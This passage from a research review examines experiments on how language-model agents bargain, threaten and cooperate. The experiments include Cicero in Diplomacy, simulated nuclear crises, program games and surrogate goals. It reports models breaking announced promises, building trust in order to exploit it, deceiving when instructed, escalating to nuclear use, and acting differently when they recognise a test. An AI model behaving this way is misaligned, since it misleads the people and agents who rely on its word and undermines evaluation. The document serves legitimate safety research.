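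The turning point was Cicero, a system for playing Diplomacy that Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented in November 2022. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their written moves at the same time. Their promises are not binding. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and planned its own. A language model then wrote messages to suit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

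Lewis's agents had haggled over books, hats and balls, whereas Cicero could arrange an alliance against a third player. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) sums up the research on Diplomacy as evidence of both impressive negotiating skill and a troubling tendency to deceive. Cicero counts against part of claim 1, that no existing system had the capacities that worried Clifton, because it had to work out what other players intended. But Meta built it for one game, whose rules set the players against one another and give them no way to make binding commitments. Researchers could soon run similar experiments on general-purpose models.

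### Crises without concessions

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that all five models Rivera's team tested escalated in some way, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available. Those models are now several generations old.

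Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved simultaneously. Occasionally an accident made a side's move more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only that side knew about the accident.

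The rival de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after 18 per cent of those at least as severe as using a tactical nuclear weapon. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of moves.

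The theory of threats had lacked this kind of number. In Clifton's threat game, the threatener gains 5 if a threat succeeds and loses 2 if it has to carry the threat out. If threats succeed a quarter of the time, the threatener loses 0.25 on average (0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 2) and would do better to make none. The 25 per cent can't be applied directly to Clifton's game, because a nuclear crisis has different payoffs and a rival that de-escalates has not necessarily conceded what the threatener wanted. But researchers can now measure the success rate for a given game and a given model.

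Payne also used the games to test deterrence theory, which predicts that neither side will attack if each believes the other's threats. He concluded that mutual credibility sped conflict up, but he ran only one game per pair, too few to show whether credibility made any difference. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini, which found each other least credible, reached the nuclear level soonest, on the first turn.

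A better-supported finding is that credibility can be a disadvantage for a model known for restraint. GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. In its four games against other models without a deadline, its opponents believed it, took advantage, and won every time. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Moments earlier, Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through as a reason to expect a conventional attack. Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one.

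Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, and Payne compares this to Richard Nixon's hope that enemies would think him mad. But the briefing had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so a model playing that leader may only have been following the briefing.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how much such results depend on chance. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country each model advised, and in many cases added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both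 Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Payne's 21 games included six for each pair of rivals, spread over different scenarios, so some of the differences he found between models could be luck. The models' differences also depended on the topic. Jensen and colleagues could statistically distinguish 27 of the 28 pairs of models on escalation, but none on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. Their scenarios were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent, which measured the models' inclinations and not their bargaining.

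These checks matter for claim 3, that nobody can correct a theory that nobody can test. Researchers can't rerun July 1914 to see whether it would have ended differently, but they can rerun a simulated crisis with language models as often as their budget allows, and can find out that their own earlier results were unreliable.

### Programs that models write and read

Program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's, had been studied almost entirely in theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) wrote that until recently such games were "limited to theoretical analysis", which is close to the original objection. They credited the change to language models' ability to write code.

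The researchers first tested whether models understand strategic programs. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a software library that Knight helped to build. They asked models to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate on all ten moves against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2 per cent of the time, so it was not just recognising names such as "tit for tat". Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

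The test is narrow, because it counts both tit-for-tat and a program that never retaliates as cooperative. A model can pass by working out whether an opponent would defect first, without working out how the opponent would respond to a defection, which a player considering defection needs to know.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, play against each other. In each round, an agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, which played ten moves of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. Each agent could then read the program its opponent had just used and write a new one. Each contest lasted ten rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive wherever it helped.

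The honest agents lost a little to the other two kinds, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. One agent instructed to deceive wrote a program for the Coin Game that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and picked the move with the best result. This is a small version of the capacity to model other agents that Clifton had worried about.

The programs made surprisingly little use of their ability to read the opponent's code, the feature that interested theorists. They examined the code most in the first round. After that, they relied much more on what the opponent had done, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat. The agents that wrote the programs still paid attention to each other's code between rounds. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, found that only 9.9 per cent of the later strategies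 did not react to the opponent's last program. Theorists were interested in program equilibrium because it allows cooperation between agents that meet only once. Agents that play ten moves and then meet again have older ways to cooperate, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether models would find the theorists' solutions when they needed them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled a large population in which the kinds of agent that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from any starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which emerged. Theorists had warned that a game can have several stable outcomes, and the same problem arose here among programs that no person had written.

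### Threats to burn money

Experiments on threats came later. Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017, and Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on them when they published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* in April 2026. The models they used were much older, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they did their extra training on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. The results are therefore out of date, but the method is still usable.

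The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a dishonest company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the rumour threat without that goal, and it should ignore the pizza threat.

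The researchers compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained the idea and asked the model to adopt the goal. The second was *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour. The third split the work into separate conversations. The model first checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. The conversation in which it decides whether to give in therefore doesn't mention that the actual threat was only to burn money. The fourth method was the same as the third, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

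Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses most closely, with the separate conversations a close second and the simple prompt much worse. The researchers also checked whether the methods made the models too eager to save money in 1,216 scenarios where it might burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The separate conversations changed the models' answers by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The researchers preferred the separate conversations overall, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of its 101 scenarios were usable.

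In Clifton's example, a surrogate goal works only if the rates at which a system refuses ordinary and surrogate threats differ by no more than about 0.14 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues took 20 answers per scenario. Even if they pooled all 101 scenarios, a refusal rate near 10 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, five times that margin. An experiment of this size can show that a method works roughly, but not that it works well enough for Clifton's payoffs. It does give developers an idea of how much wider they would need to make the margin.

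In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial because they would have refused every surrogate threat too. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote their instructions until the models gave in to some threats, refused others and mostly ignored the pointless ones. The experiment shows that developers can get a model to respond to threats in a particular way, but not how a model would respond without such instructions. The threats were also fixed text, with no agent making them, so the test could not show whether an extortionist would find the surrogate goal credible, which Clifton had thought was the hard part, and change its target.

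### Promises in words and promises in code

A program commits an agent in a limited way because it runs as written, but an agent can break a promise it makes in a message. *From Apology to Action* (2026) includes exchanges between models that could talk between rounds of a game of cooperation and defection. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both sides then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed that both cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Elsewhere Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, which looks more like confusion than deception. These exchanges are selected illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often models break promises.

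Payne's games show how often the models did what they had announced, though not how often they kept promises. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and Gemini did so in half. At low levels of escalation, Claude matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne calls this a deliberate way of building trust and then exploiting it. Someone who ran only low-stakes tests would have thought Claude fairly trustworthy.

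In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents that can't rely on each other's word negotiate contracts before they play. Some contracts become structured terms that software enforces. Others stay in ordinary language, and a separate model judges how they apply. A researcher can then compare agreements that execute automatically with agreements whose meaning the parties may dispute. Before language models, no machine could have drafted or interpreted the second kind. Because a contract needs the consent of both sides, the design leaves out the danger Kokotajlo described, a commitment race in which each side binds itself without asking the other.

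Understanding the other side helps these agents less than theorists might have expected. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language-model negotiators can work out what the other party wants and move their offers in that direction, but don't reliably get anything in return. A skilled negotiator who learns that the buyer cares most about the delivery date will offer an earlier date in exchange for a higher price. These agents tend to offer the earlier date without asking for the higher price.

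Kokotajlo had feared that agents who understood their rivals well would keep adapting to them. The negotiators do adapt, but nobody had threatened them, and they seem to do so out of a habit of accommodation. Payne's models, by contrast, never conceded anything. The experiments used different settings, and someone who had seen only one of them would have misjudged whether language models give way.

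### How much evidence there is of conflict

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a review of the subject by Hammond and colleagues. Its 44 authors include Clifton, Leibo, Foerster and Conitzer, and come from most of the traditions behind the subject. They divided failures involving several AI systems into three kinds. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate by agents that have the same goal, *conflict* is a failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ, and *collusion* is cooperation that other people don't want, such as price-fixing.

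The report contains 13 case studies. Each is a historical event, a published result or, where the team had neither, a new experiment. Five illustrate conflict, one miscoordination and two collusion, and the other five concern different problems, such as the spread of false information. Four of the conflict cases come from published research and one from history. For miscoordination, the team had to run its own experiment.

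On this count, there was ample evidence of conflict among AI systems by 2025, but the count depends on a broad definition. Hammond and colleagues call an outcome "conflict" if the parties' interests partly differ and some other outcome would be better for one party and worse for none. This includes overfishing as well as war. Their discussion of conflict covers coercion and extortion, but none of the 13 cases is an experiment in which one AI system extorts another. The fifth conflict case, on automated deterrence, is the historical one. The number of cases also reflects the team's aim of finding an illustration for each risk.

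The broad definition of conflict includes overusing a shared resource. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in simulations of a fishery, a pasture and a limit on industrial pollution. Groups of agents shared each resource and would lose it if they took too much. Even with the best models, the resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases. Once one agent took more than its share, others often did the same. Hammond and colleagues compare this with the research on learning agents that Leibo and others began in 2017, in which agents fought more when apples were scarce. This is some evidence against claim 2, that results from simpler systems would not carry over to advanced ones, at least for the broad finding that agents sharing a scarce resource tend to leave one another worse off.

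The team's own experiment on miscoordination also repeats an earlier result. The team fine-tuned one model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. These two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training. Stastny's agents had failed in the concert game in much the same way, after learning conventions that worked well among agents that shared them.

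Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They did not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals. More capable agents might even produce worse outcomes. If that is right, finding that today's models rarely come into conflict would be only weak reassurance about later models.

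### The case against another Prisoner's Dilemma

The most serious recent criticism of these experiments comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds many of them. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli, who helps run its research and grants, argues that toy experiments on current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She argues that simple games are too unlike real situations, and that in more complicated games researchers can't tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or merely failed to understand.

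Small changes in wording that leave a game's structure the same can also change what models do. Jensen and colleagues cite a case in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games probably appear often in training data, so a model may give the textbook answer to a familiar game but act differently when it meets the same incentives in an unfamiliar form. Training models to be helpful and harmless also distorts the results, because the behavior of such models probably reveals little about agents trained for other purposes.

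Tilli also argues that present models are not very good at pursuing goals, so an agent may cooperate because it has failed to notice that it could gain by defecting. Researchers who mistook this for good character would be falsely reassured. Tilli adds that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and an invented nuclear crisis is fairly easy to recognise as a test.

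Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results fit the point about textbooks. They chose the Coin Game partly because agents would have to invent strategies for it, whereas strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma are common in the training data. Honest agents remained competitive in the Prisoner's Dilemma but died out in the Coin Game. The researchers' explanation is that reciprocity is harder to program when it involves moving around a grid, and this may fully account for the difference. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate both in sharing a network and in a market where each firm decides how much to produce, but adds that the results depend on the prompt and the model. In the market, cooperation between firms also harms their customers.

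There is some evidence that simple games do predict behaviour in more complex ones. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's was flexible. Payne saw similar tendencies in the later models he used in his nuclear games, but GPT-5.2 behaved like the earlier OpenAI models only until it faced a deadline.

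Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties of agents one at a time, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment when doing so is against its interests, whether it can tell if others are trustworthy, and whether it will use threats. Researchers would test each property with many tasks, some of which the agent might not recognise as tests, and would separately work out how each property affects what happens when agents interact. For example, Piatti and colleagues found that agents preserved a shared resource better when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Games would still be useful for checking predictions. Tilli admits that if researchers leave out an important property or define it badly, much of their work may have to be redone.

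Researchers can also study assistant training without waiting for agents trained in some other way. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares models with and without this training in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. Players in the bargaining games divide sums ranging from $100 to $1 million.

### The claims after language models

Claim 1 no longer holds for modelling others. Language models can predict what a program will do from its code, and can often tell what a rival wants or is about to do, even if they use this knowledge poorly. A weaker form of the claim still holds for commitment and self-modification. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many results on credible commitment and mutual transparency were still very much theoretical. Researchers have since had models write programs, negotiate contracts and respond to surrogate threats,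 but in each case they supplied the device and told the models to use it. Sistla's agents rewrote their programs between rounds, but not their own goals. None of these experiments gave a model a chance to decide, unasked, that it would be better off unable to back down. That behaviour is central to Kokotajlo's argument, and a researcher could now design a test for it.

Claim 3 has held up worst. Researchers can measure how often threats succeed, how closely a model follows a surrogate goal and whether agents use the code they can read, and each of these measurements could have contradicted a theorist's prediction. The claim still holds only for quantities too small or too rare to measure, such as a difference of 0.14 percentage points in how often a system refuses.

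Claim 2 has changed most. In 2020 it concerned the gap between simple learning agents and imagined advanced ones. Now it concerns the gap between a model in a test and the same model at work, or next year's model. Some findings have held across different kinds of system, including the clash of conventions and the ruin of shared resources. Others have not held even across two scenarios in the same study. The methods that Foerster and others developed for shaping how an opponent learns worked on small agents, but when Hammond and colleagues wrote, nobody had really transferred them to language-model agents. The claim may be true of one result and false of the next, so it no longer makes much sense to accept or reject it as a whole.

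Claim 4, that money and talent should go elsewhere or wait, is harder to test, but the experiments bear on it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner took the idea of program equilibrium from a 2004 paper and the Coin Game from research on learning agents. Oesterheld and colleagues tested a proposal that was older than any of their models. Without that earlier work, they would have had capable systems but much less idea of what to test. Someone who had favoured waiting could answer that the experiments became cheap only after 2022. Tilli grants that it is intrinsically hard to do meaningful work on risks that have not yet materialised and that depend on properties current models lack, but she does not think this is a reason to wait for agents that have those properties.
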